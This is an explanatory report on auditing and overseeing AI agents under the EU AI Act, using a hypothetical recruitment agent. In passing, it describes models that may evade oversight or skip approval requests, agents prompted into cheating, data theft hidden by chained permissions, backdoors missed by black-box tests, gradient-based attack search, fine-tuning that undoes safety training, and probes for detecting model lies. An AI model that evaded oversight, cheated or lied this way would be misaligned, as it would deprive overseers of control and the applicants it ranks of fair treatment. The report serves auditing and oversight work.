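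Data protection law overrides the AI Act's minimum retention period, so the employer can't justify keeping everything by citing Article 12 alone. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's data protection authority also wants agents' memory to be kept separate for different users and purposes, subject to strict time limits, and erasable. To erase a CV, the employer has to delete any summary of it in the agent's notes as well as the copy in its database.

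Deleting entries from a hash chain normally breaks it. The system in *aiAuthZ* avoids this by storing an encrypted copy of the personal data next to a hash of the original. The chain covers the hash and the decision but not the encrypted copy. When the retention period ends, the system wipes the encrypted copy and records the deletion as a new entry, and the chain still passes verification.

The firm can then prove that the agent rejected someone at 09:31:41, but it can no longer rerun the agent on the CV or test the decision for bias. An applicant who kept the exact file could still supply it, and the hash would confirm that it was the one the agent read. For applicants who didn't keep the file, the firm should check for bias before it deletes the data.

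A partial solution is to decide separately how long to keep each field. Zhao recommends that the second record hold only what the auditor's decision rule needs. To check that a recruiter approved every rejection, the auditor needs the recipient, a hash of the email, the approval and the time, but not the CV.

### How much a person can oversee

According to Nannini and colleagues, effective oversight under Article 14 does not always mean approval in advance, because the Act requires measures that are "appropriate and proportionate". But if the risk analysis shows that an irreversible action would leave an unacceptable risk, checking it afterwards is not enough. A rejection email is a borderline case because the employer can apologise and invite the applicant after all, but only until it fills the job.

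An employer has three main options. The workload figures below assume that the agent takes four actions for each of the 60 applicants: it opens the application, confirms the degree, writes a score and sends an email.

| Method | Decisions per vacancy | Time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 240 | 2 hours, at 30 seconds each | Most decisions are trivial, so attention drifts |
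| Approve only risky actions, here the 40 rejections | 40 | 2 hours, at 3 minutes each | Someone must decide correctly which actions are risky |
| Review a sample of six rejections afterwards | 6 | 18 minutes, at 3 minutes each | The emails have already gone out |

A recruiter who approves only an agent's rejections can spend six times as long on each decision as one who approves every action in the same two hours. Approving every action is probably worse, even though it looks stricter, because most of the time goes on clicks such as permission to open a CV. Reviewing six rejections takes little time and can reveal a pattern across vacancies, but it would probably miss a mistake that affected only one applicant.

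The time a recruiter takes can differ greatly from the time the employer allows. In the sample trace, someone approved 40 rejections 32 seconds after opening the ranking, which is 0.8 seconds per applicant. The log records a human approval, but it also shows that nobody could have read the applications in that time.

Even attentive reviewers miss a lot. Dai and colleagues showed people and AI models 115 agent records, along with a copy of each containing one careful alteration, and asked whether each record had been changed. Three people read each record, and the majority answer was used.

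| Reader | Altered records identified | Unaltered records wrongly called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Three people, by majority | 37% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |

If two of the 40 rejections rested on altered records, reviewers with the human panel's error rates would miss both about 40% of the time (0.63 × 0.63) and would wrongly question about four of the other 38. The real rates for hiring could be quite different, since the volunteers read programming records and were looking for tampering rather than bad decisions. Newer models may also do better than the three in the table, but even they can't compare a log with events that the software never recorded.

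According to Jenkins and colleagues, an overseer needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures to follow. The recruiter in the trace had the power and the authority, but saw only a ranking. An employer whose overseer lacks information and procedures may end up with what Nannini and colleagues, citing the legal scholar Fink, call a "liability sponge", a person who takes the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

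The approval step also has to be outside the model. Nannini and colleagues warn that a model may have learned in training to evade oversight, and that instructing it to ask for approval first does not guarantee that it will ask. A safer design is an email tool that cannot send a rejection unless the authorisation server holds an approval for it. Software can also hold back only the steps that depend on a pending approval. The agent can then keep ranking applicants for other jobs, which gives the employer less reason to drop the check.

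Spain's data protection authority says an agent should have human oversight if it handles untrusted input, has access to sensitive data and takes actions that affect people. The recruitment agent does all three, since strangers write the CVs, the CVs contain personal information, and the agent sends the rejections.

A European draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, might include more detail on how to design these checks. Oversight was originally part of the same draft as logging. The separate draft was open for comment until 7 October 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a notice from DIN, Germany's standards body. DIN sells the draft from €105.

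### Whether oversight needs evidence for each action

Some people want evidence of oversight for every important action. Sirkkavaara (2026), in *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read, export and delete data. Each action can pass a safety test on its own, but together they can amount to stealing the data and hiding the theft. Sirkkavaara therefore wants software to allow each important action, refuse it or refer it to a person, and to record why. Nannini and colleagues argue that without records of how people used their authority over individual actions, a provider can show that it designed oversight but not that oversight took place.

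Remy Wehrung replied to Sirkkavaara that the more basic question is why anyone gave the agent all three permissions. Wehrung also warned that constant checks could make agents useless, and compared them to regulating a bank by reviewing every employee's keystrokes. Sirkkavaara answered that banks do score every transaction automatically and send only a few to a person.

Keeping a record of every action does not require a person to approve each one, so the two positions are closer than they look. The AI Act does not expressly require such a record for hiring tools, but an employer without one would struggle to prove that its recruiters had exercised any judgement. Wehrung is right that narrower permissions should come first, since no one needs to watch for deletions if the agent can't delete data.

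Sirkkavaara promotes an open-source tool for this kind of logging, but overstates what a hash chain can do by suggesting that it reveals tampering without a trusted third party. Sirkkavaara's proposal that software should report how uncertain its risk scores are is more useful. A risk score of 0.4 that could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85 deserves a person's attention more than one that is almost certainly between 0.35 and 0.45.

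Zhao suggests letting a person approve a defined batch through the authorisation server, partly because approving actions one at a time may encourage people to click without thinking. For the 40 rejections, the server could record the names and exact emails that the recruiter approved, and the email tool would send nothing else. The employer could also set the software to lock the approve button until the recruiter had opened all 40 applications, and to log how long each stayed open.

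## Whether an audit still holds after the system changes

Even if the recruitment firm has tested its agent on thousands of CVs, keeps complete records and has given recruiters time to read applications, its test results describe only the version it tested. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can be accurate when the auditor reaches it and misleading within days or weeks. The AI Act deals with this mainly through the concept of substantial modification, which comes from the law on physical products. The concept suits a machine upgraded once a year better than an agent whose many parts change at different times.

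### What can change, and who would notice

| What can change | Who controls it | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer | The firm, if the version name changes or it reruns its tests |
| Which model the agent uses | The firm, until the developer retires a version | Both companies |
| System prompt (the agent's standing instructions) | The firm | The firm; employers see only different rankings |
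| Safeguards | The developer for filters on the model, the firm for approval steps | Whichever company made the change |
| Tools | The firm and its suppliers | Possibly nobody, if a supplier alters its own service |
| Memory | The agent writes it, within limits the firm sets | Nobody, unless someone compares saved copies |
| Retrieved data | Employers and applicants | The employer, for job requirements; a shift in the kind of applicant shows up only in statistics |

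A change in one system can also degrade another that is itself unchanged. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a hospital where one vendor's system scores patients' risk before surgery and another vendor's system uses the score to set its alarms on the ward. If the first vendor recalibrates its scores, the alarms may become less reliable. The recruitment agent depends in the same way on the outside agent that confirms degrees.

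Even an unchanged agent can behave differently in new surroundings. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine. An improved version did much better in the company's offices, but the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters.

The companies involved may not tell each other about changes. Schnurr finds that the AI Act contains few rules on how they should do so, and no direct duty on a company that modifies another's system to inform the original provider. The recruitment firm would therefore be wise to put a notice period for model changes in its contract with the developer.

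### When a change requires a new assessment

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. A system changed in this way needs a new conformity assessment, even if the same customer keeps using it.

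Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This account relies on the European Commission's *Article 43*, which shows the text from before the 2026 amendments.

Schnurr applies the definition to a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer also uses it to judge staff for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings, it has probably made a substantial modification. The answer is much less clear if the retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies, retrains it on the past year's applications, or lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings. The answer is also unclear if the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version that significantly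 affects accuracy.

The Act's wording adds to the uncertainty. Article 3(23) requires that a change actually affect compliance, but Recital 128 refers to any change that "may affect" it. Replacing a language model always could affect compliance, so it would always meet the recital's wording. Under Article 3(23)'s narrower wording, the firm would have to test the new model before it knew whether the replacement counted.

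Whether a change counts as a substantial modification also depends on what the provider wrote in its first assessment. Schnurr calls the breadth of that assessment a strategic choice, because a broad one makes later changes easier to present as foreseen. A sentence such as "we will move to newer models as they appear" should not be enough, since nobody can assess a model that does not exist yet. A list of tests that every new model must pass and limits it must stay within would be a much better basis. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*, the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, but Schnurr still described them as forthcoming in June 2026.

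### When someone else becomes the provider

An employer that substantially modifies the recruitment agent takes over the provider's duties. This gives employers a reason to choose changes that look small. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that a deployer might adjust a model through prompts instead of fine-tuning so that it can argue the change was not substantial, even if the effect is the same.

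Sorting changes by technique would reward this. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reports a proposal by Hacker and Holweg to treat system prompts, document retrieval and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial changes, and larger fine-tuning and training on human feedback as substantial ones. This would be easy to apply, but a short instruction can greatly change an agent's behavior. In Vaid's experiments, one extra sentence made agents much more likely to cheat. An employer that tells the agent to "prefer continuous employment" could change more rankings than one that lightly fine-tunes the model.

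A different test applies to companies that modify a general-purpose model. The law firm CMS's guide *General-purpose AI models* explains that they become providers of the modified model only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) gives a working threshold: the modification uses a third of the computing power used to train the original. The recruitment firm would use far less than that to fine-tune on past applications, but it would still have to consider whether the fine-tuning had substantially modified its agent.

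The Act is even less clear about copies. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, points out that the Act has no test for whether two systems in use at the same time count as the same one. Suppose 30 employers each use a copy of the agent with its own job requirements and memory, and an authority finds that one copy marks applicants down for career breaks. Without such a test, it is uncertain whether the finding applies to the other 29 copies.

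Ferrario proposes treating systems as the same if they have the same function, must meet the same requirements and meet them to the same degree. This is sensible because it would make the firm measure each copy. But a language model's results vary from run to run, so "the same degree" would need a tolerance. Ferrario also offers a conceptual framework, not a tested procedure.

### Whether an agent that drifts can comply

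Nannini and colleagues argue that some agents change in ways that the Act's requirements cannot accommodate. They accept an agent that picks from a documented list of tools or looks up documents as expected, if the provider tested and recorded this behaviour. An agent that updates its own weights while in use may need a new assessment unless the provider planned for the updates. They are most concerned about unanticipated drift, such as when notes accumulate in an agent's memory or the agent starts combining tools in a new way.

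Their argument has four steps:

1. After release, a provider must be able to show that its high-risk system still meets the requirements on logging, oversight, accuracy and robustness.
2. To show this, the provider has to know whether the agent is still behaving within the limits it assessed.
3. If the provider cannot detect and describe drift, it cannot distinguish a real change from an agent's normal variation.
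4. A high-risk agent with untraceable drift therefore fails the requirements, and nobody may put it on the EU market.

Nannini and colleagues called this the current legal position in April 2026. But the requirements will not apply to hiring tools until December 2027, so the argument does not yet prevent the firm from selling its agent.

The second step can also be challenged. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and a monitoring plan, and a provider could plausibly satisfy both by checking samples, without accounting for every shift in behaviour. Even if the argument is sound, it applies only to agents whose drift is untraceable, and Nannini and colleagues do not estimate how many such agents there are. They cite a study by Rath that measured drift in teams of agents, which suggests that at least some drift can be traced. But Rath also found that performance did not decline at a steady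 rate, which makes occasional checks less reliable.

The best reply is that a provider can set limits in advance and monitor the agent against them. Nannini and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which providers save versioned copies of an agent's tools, memory and policies, compare its behaviour with the original assessment, and reassess it when drift passes a set threshold.

The recruitment firm could save the agent's memory every week. Each month it could have the agent rank the same 200 pairs of CVs twice, once with January's memory and once with the current one. If everything else is the same, a consistent difference between the two sets of rankings must come from the memory. The firm could then use logs to help find the notes that caused the difference.

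This reply works only for behaviour the firm thought to measure. A test on career breaks will not reveal that the agent has started to mark down foreign degrees. The firm can reduce the risk by limiting how much the agent's behaviour can change, for instance by wiping its memory after each vacancy and fixing its list of tools. Nannini and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest against agents with unlimited memory and a free choice of tools. A firm that wants to sell such an agent for hiring should have to explain why the agent needs these features.

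Product law offers little help with gradual change. Nannini and colleagues note that the EU's general guide to product rules has a three-part test for software changes, which suits separate updates. An agent drifts without anyone releasing an update, so there may be no particular day on which it became a new product.

### Confirming that the model is the one assessed

The recruitment firm reaches its model over the internet and cannot see which model answers. A developer could switch to a compressed version to save money. A reseller could charge for an expensive model and send some requests to a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this "model substitution" and also considers providers that try to evade benchmark tests.

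An outsider could check whether the deployed model is the one that was assessed in three ways. The first is to take a cryptographic hash of the weights at the assessment and later compare it with a hash of the weights on the developer's server. The second is hardware attestation, in which a processor records what software and files it loads and signs the record with a key that the manufacturer built in. The third is to compare the deployed model's answers statistically with those of the assessed model.

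| Check | What it can prove | Cost | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | The file is identical to the one assessed | Low: at a gigabyte a second, hashing two terabytes takes 33 minutes | Someone trusted must have access to the file; the hash does not show that this file answered customers |
| Hardware attestation | A particular machine loaded the assessed file and software | The developer needs suitable processors and may have to adapt its software | Outsiders must trust the chip's security, and must link customers' requests to that machine |
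| Statistical comparison | The answers probably did, or did not, come from the assessed model | Queries, and in some methods running the model as well | Rare substitutions and honest differences in set-up are hard to tell apart |

A hash may also be stricter than an auditor wants. If the developer stores the same weights in another number format, the hash changes completely, even though the model may behave almost identically.

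Only the statistical methods work without the developer's help, and several of them have practical limits. *KBF* (2026) identifies a model by testing it on obscure facts at the edge of its knowledge, which a cheaper model often gets wrong. In simulations, the method caught 95% of dishonest resellers that sent as few as 15% of requests to another model. A reseller that did this with 2% of requests would be harder to catch, but the substitution would still affect about one of the 60 applicants for a job.

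*KBF* compares the reseller with the developer's official service, so it would not reveal a change that the developer made to both. The recruitment firm could store the official answers on the day of its assessment and ask the same questions every week. A sudden change in the answers would be a reason to ask the developer whether it had replaced the model, though not proof that it had.

*API-TAIL* (2026) instead has the auditor run the advertised model and calculate how probable each returned text would be if that model had written it. An honest provider may use different settings from the auditor, so the method has to allow for a range of legitimate set-ups. It also requires the model's weights, so most outsiders can't use it on closed models.

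*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that methods based only on output or style are often not robust against realistic substitution. It instead uses the reasoning summaries that hosted models provide. For high-stakes uses, regulators would do better to require attestation than to rely on outsiders to catch a provider trying to hide a substitution. But proof that the model is unchanged would not show whether the firm's own prompt, tools or memory had changed.

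### Findings that expire

Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state the conditions under which it is valid, and to lapse automatically when an important condition no longer holds. They would combine periodic in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, with reviews after major releases or serious incidents. Software would continuously monitor things that change quickly, such as a model's behaviour and a system's configuration.

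For the recruitment firm, this could look as follows.

| Finding | Valid only while | How the firm would know |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ranks men and women alike, within stated limits | The model version, prompt and tools are unchanged | Software compares version numbers before every run |
| No rejection goes out without approval | The email tool's permissions are unchanged | An alert when anyone edits them |
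| Staff investigate complaints properly | The procedure is unchanged, for at most 12 months | A yearly review |

Automatic expiry matters most when a firm assesses itself, because without it the firm also decides whether its own results are out of date. But if the conditions were so strict that every small security fix cancelled a finding, the firm might delay fixes, or customers might learn to ignore expired findings. Schnurr similarly warns that a very broad reading of "substantial modification" would discourage companies from improving their systems, and wants the term to exclude routine updates. Schnurr's paper is part of a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from that exclusion, but the concern is reasonable.

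Schnurr also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification. Suppose five updates each lower the women's impact ratio by 0.02, taking it from 0.90 to 0.80. If the firm compares each version only with the one before, it will see five negligible changes. Comparing the latest version with the original would show the full drop.

### Two model replacements in one year

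The following example is set in 2028, when the high-risk duties will apply to hiring tools. The dates and figures are invented.

| Date | What happens | Status of the bias finding |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | The firm assesses the agent on model version 5.1. The women's impact ratio is 0.92, and a career break costs two places on average. The firm sets limits for any later version: a ratio of at least 0.85 and a loss of at most four places | Valid for 5.1 |
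| 6 March | The developer announces that it will retire 5.1 on 2 May | Valid until 2 May at the latest |
| 20 April | The firm tests version 5.2. The ratio is 0.90, and a career break costs three places | Renewed for 5.2 |
| 2 May | The agent moves to 5.2 | Valid for 5.2 |
| 4 September | The developer announces that 6.0 will replace 5.2 on 2 October | Valid until 2 October at the latest |
| 18 September | The firm tests 6.0. The ratio is 0.91, but a career break costs nine places | Not renewed for 6.0 |

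The firm has a good case that the move to 5.2 was not a substantial modification. It foresaw the replacement, set limits beforehand and showed that the new version met them. It should add the results to its technical file, but it probably does not need a new conformity assessment.

Version 6.0 is outside the limits, although its impact ratio is slightly better than that of 5.2. Suppose the firm adds an instruction to disregard career breaks, tests again, and finds that the loss falls back to three places. Under Schnurr's rule of thumb, drawn from the EU's product guide, a change is substantial if it goes beyond the original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and requires new protective measures. The added instruction is such a measure, so the firm should carry out a new assessment. The product guide does not require the firm to repeat tests on aspects that the change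 does not affect, but a new model affects most of the agent's behaviour.

A new assessment should not be a great burden for a firm that assesses itself, since the firm would need most of the tests anyway. If the firm cannot finish the assessment by 2 October, it should stop the agent from ranking applicants until the assessment is complete.

If the firm had released the agent in November 2027, it would have a stronger reason to call both replacements minor, because admitting to a significant design change would bring the agent under the high-risk duties for the first time.

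The replacements also affect people the agent has already rejected. Suppose it rejected the applicant ranked 41st on 12 April and the applicant complains on 5 October. The logs should still exist, because the six-month minimum for keeping them has not passed, but version 5.1 has been unavailable since May. Running the CV on 6.0 would only show how a different model treats it.

The firm could have prevented this by testing altered versions of rejected CVs before 5.1 became unavailable. At €2 an applicant, testing all 40 rejections for one vacancy would cost €80. The firm could also have negotiated a year's access to retired versions, so that an authority could repeat the tests itself.

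## How much access an auditor or regulator needs

If the recruitment firm negotiated a year's access to retired versions of its model, an authority could repeat the firm's tests, but it could still only send in CVs and read the answers. Whether that is enough depends on what the authority wants to check. Any further access would depend on the authority's legal powers and on how safely the developer could provide it.

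### From queries to weights

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) divides access into four main kinds, and later papers still use its terms.

| Kind of access | What the auditor gets | What an auditor of the recruitment agent could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and reads outputs | Compare the ranks of altered CVs |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next token | See how close the model came to giving another score |
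| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change would affect the output), and fine-tuning | Find out whether the model infers applicants' sex |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, internal test results and help from staff | Learn which bias tests the developer has already run |

Researchers draw the line between white-box and grey-box access in different places. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access. But some developers offer fine-tuning through an online service without releasing the weights, and other researchers call that grey-box access.

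Black-box access also varies a lot. One auditor may get only the public product, while another gets a version without safety filters, versions from partway through training, and the raw chain of thought. An auditor who reports "black-box access" should therefore specify which version they queried and which safeguards were on.

Access to a model's output probabilities can greatly reduce the number of test runs an auditor needs. Suppose that, for one CV, the model begins its answer with "reject" 0.1% of the time. An auditor who sees only the answers needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, while one who also sees the probabilities can read off the 0.1% after one run. The reduction is smaller for long answers, because a model can express the same decision in many ways.

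### The argument over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests are useful but too weak for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of. Such tests often miss backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The auditor also can't test the parts of a system separately, so if it refuses a dangerous request, the auditor can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

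With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to search for failures. Software calculates which changes to a prompt would most increase the chance of a harmful answer, makes them and repeats, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the wording. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way on open models, then tried them on the closed ones. An auditor who can fine-tune a model can also find out which dangerous skills it still has, because training it on a small number of harmful examples can undo much of its safety training.

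Casper and colleagues also claim that white-box access can provide evidence that a fault is absent. Their example is a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. If no classifier can tell from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't adapting its answers in this way. This is a good idea, but the evidence is only as strong as the classifier, since a better one might find what the first missed. In the auditing games on hidden behaviours, tools that read activations helped less than well-chosen prompts.

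Access to the developer's documents and staff can save an auditor time. Developers may spend weeks finding settings that make fine-tuning work on a particular model, and an auditor without those settings has to find them independently.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, and more only where the audit needs it. Black-box evidence is always about the system's behaviour, which evidence from code or training data may not be. The same test works on different companies' models and still works after a developer changes its training methods. Black-box access also costs less and exposes fewer secrets. The paper acknowledges that black-box tests can't establish what developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

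The paper treats an audit as a statistical test to work out how much more access to give the auditor. The auditor starts with a presumption, such as "the agent treats men and women alike", sets acceptable rates of false alarms and missed faults, and then calculates how much evidence would overturn the presumption. This works well for an impact ratio, but it is much harder to apply to questions such as whether a model would deceive its developer, because nobody knows how to reliably estimate the chance of missing such deception.

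The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both hold that the access an auditor needs depends on the purpose of the audit, and neither claims that black-box access is always enough. They differ mainly on how often an auditor should examine the model's internals.

### Three levels for frontier models

The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define that term precisely. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each including everything in the one before.

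| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions with fewer safeguards and the chain of thought | Standing instructions, topics in the training data, safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Adds output probabilities, ordinary fine-tuning and control over how the model picks tokens | Adds tool settings and detailed test methods | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capability |
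| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and fine-tuning towards any target the evaluator chooses | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | A release that depends on the results |

They match these levels to three standards in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. This is their own interpretation, and they concede that others may read the Code differently. They relied on public information about what companies provide, so some evaluators may have had more access than was publicly reported.

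Time is often the scarcest resource. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they usually can't design new ones or repeat those that failed, and they may not have time to read a long internal report. Access to output probabilities can save some time by reducing the number of runs needed. If an evaluation takes longer, however, the developer may change the model before it is finished.

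Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly within reach of frontier companies. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box access on a closed model, so most of the evidence that such access helps comes from open models.

### Trading access for data and computing power

An auditor who can't see inside a model might make up for it with more queries or better analysis. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured when this works.

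The researchers simulated an auditor with a probe, a small neural network that they trained to carry out one audit task. They varied how many of the model's layers the probe had access to, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how many parameters, or adjustable numbers, it had, which stood for computing power. They trained the probe 64 times with each of many combinations of these resources and looked for combinations that performed equally well. If two combinations with different amounts of access did so, an auditor could trade one resource for another.

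| Task | Models audited | What the probe had to find |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 1,650 small classifiers | The difference between the model's average predictions for two groups |
| Falsified responses | 1,500 small classifiers | Whether the developer had reported the model's response to a different input |
| Lies | Four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Whether a reply was a lie |

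In the fairness task, data and computing power mattered most. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Increasing the queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, except with the smaller probes. Access to the model's layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. For comparison, an agent that puts forward 30% of men and 24% of women has a gap of 0.06, which an auditor with too few queries could easily miss. The result makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and collecting more outputs gives a better estimate of each average.

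In the second task, a dishonest developer received one query but returned the model's response to another. The researchers chose the other query so that the reported answer was wrong but looked plausible. They scored the probe by its AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen falsified response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.50, and a perfect probe scores 1.

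When the probe had access only to the model's yes-or-no predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a plausible "yes" looks the same whether or not it belongs to the query. Adding the model's raw score raised AUROC by 0.08 on average. The layer nearest the output then added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05, probably because it kept information about the input that later layers had lost. Extra queries helped little after about 100 per model.

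Even with full access, an auditor was far from certain on average, with an AUROC of about 0.69. A dishonest developer could also try to falsify the activations, though Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than changing an answer.

The third task used a benchmark in which a language model received a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie only if the model normally answered the same question correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

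| What the probe had | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

Looking inside the model once therefore helped slightly more than having 30 times as many transcripts. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 on average, while each additional layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

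The results behind these averages varied by model. With only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model where more transcripts could make up for missing layers. A regulator that set its access rules after testing on Gemma might conclude that auditors barely need internal access.

The probe did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in its training data. With full access and the most data, its AUROC fell from 0.99 to an average of 0.67. In one new setting, models under pressure chose a different answer from the one they normally gave, and the probe scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. Adding training transcripts generally made these results slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probe had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which are absent when a model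 lies for another reason.

### What these results mean for frontier models

The classifiers in the first two tasks take five numbers as input and have three hidden layers, the largest with 32 neurons, so an auditor can't infer from them how many queries a frontier model would need or which of its layers would be most useful. The fairness result should still apply to the recruitment agent, in that an authority with enough CVs can measure from the agent's rankings whether it favours men on average, without access to the weights. This would take far more than 100 queries, because CVs vary much more than five numbers do.

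The second result is a reason to be cautious about relying on a developer's own account of its model's answers. An authority can avoid part of the problem by running the queries itself, although the developer might still route them to a different model.

The lie detection results come from real language models, but they are smaller than frontier models and the lies came from a benchmark. A frontier model may recognise the test or represent dishonesty differently. For each combination of resources, the charts show the best of 64 runs on the test data, and a real auditor wouldn't know which run was best. But better methods might get more out of the same access. An AUROC of 0.98 on open models is therefore a poor guide to what an auditor would achieve on a frontier model. The fall to 0.67 deserves more attention, because an auditor of a frontier model would be looking for lies that nobody had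 planned, with few confirmed examples to train on.

Goyal and colleagues want rules to specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit. Based on their results, an auditor who is refused access to a model's activations should accept more queries instead when auditing for bias, but not when auditing for falsified responses.

### What the Commission can demand

An inspector needs the power to get access, whatever level of access would be ideal. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to use three powers over providers of general-purpose models.

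Under *Article 91*, the European Commission may request the documentation that a developer must keep, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The second, in the European Commission's *Article 92*, is to evaluate the model itself. The AI Office can do this if the documents are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and may demand access to the model through an online interface or other technical means, including source code.

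Under the third, *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that a developer comply, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered.

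Article 92 mentions source code but not weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, is much more explicit. A request for access may cover:

- the model's weights and source code
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs
- every level of access that the developer gives its own employees

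The last item is especially useful because it means the Commission doesn't have to list tools it doesn't know about. If the developer's researchers have software for reading activations, the Commission can ask to use it. The Commission may also set a minimum connection speed, since an evaluation that needs thousands of runs could fail on a slow connection. In Charnock and colleagues' terms, the Commission can demand at least AL3.

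The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that could track the inspection, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer that could read the inspectors' queries might work out what they were testing and train its next model to pass. But the logs could show whether an inspector had copied something without permission, and Charnock and colleagues recommend keeping such records. As a sensible compromise, the Commission could keep its own log, which a court could examine if a developer alleged a leak.

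In urgent cases, the regulation lets the Commission temporarily keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage.

These powers would not help much with the applicant ranked 41st, because they are for checking the developer's own duties and systemic risks, not how an agent ranks applicants. The Commission could check whether the developer had accurately documented its methods for detecting bias. The deepest access is therefore available for the largest risks, while a national authority investigating a hiring complaint can't get the weights from the recruitment firm and would mostly have to rely on queries. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that queries may be enough to detect average differences between men and women.

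### First use of the powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in their dealings with the EU.

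Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the European Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. It also asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model and how they monitor models after release. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the Commission had sent questions about safety and security, but did not name the developers. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reports that more than 30 companies worldwide received requests, most of which may have concerned copyright.

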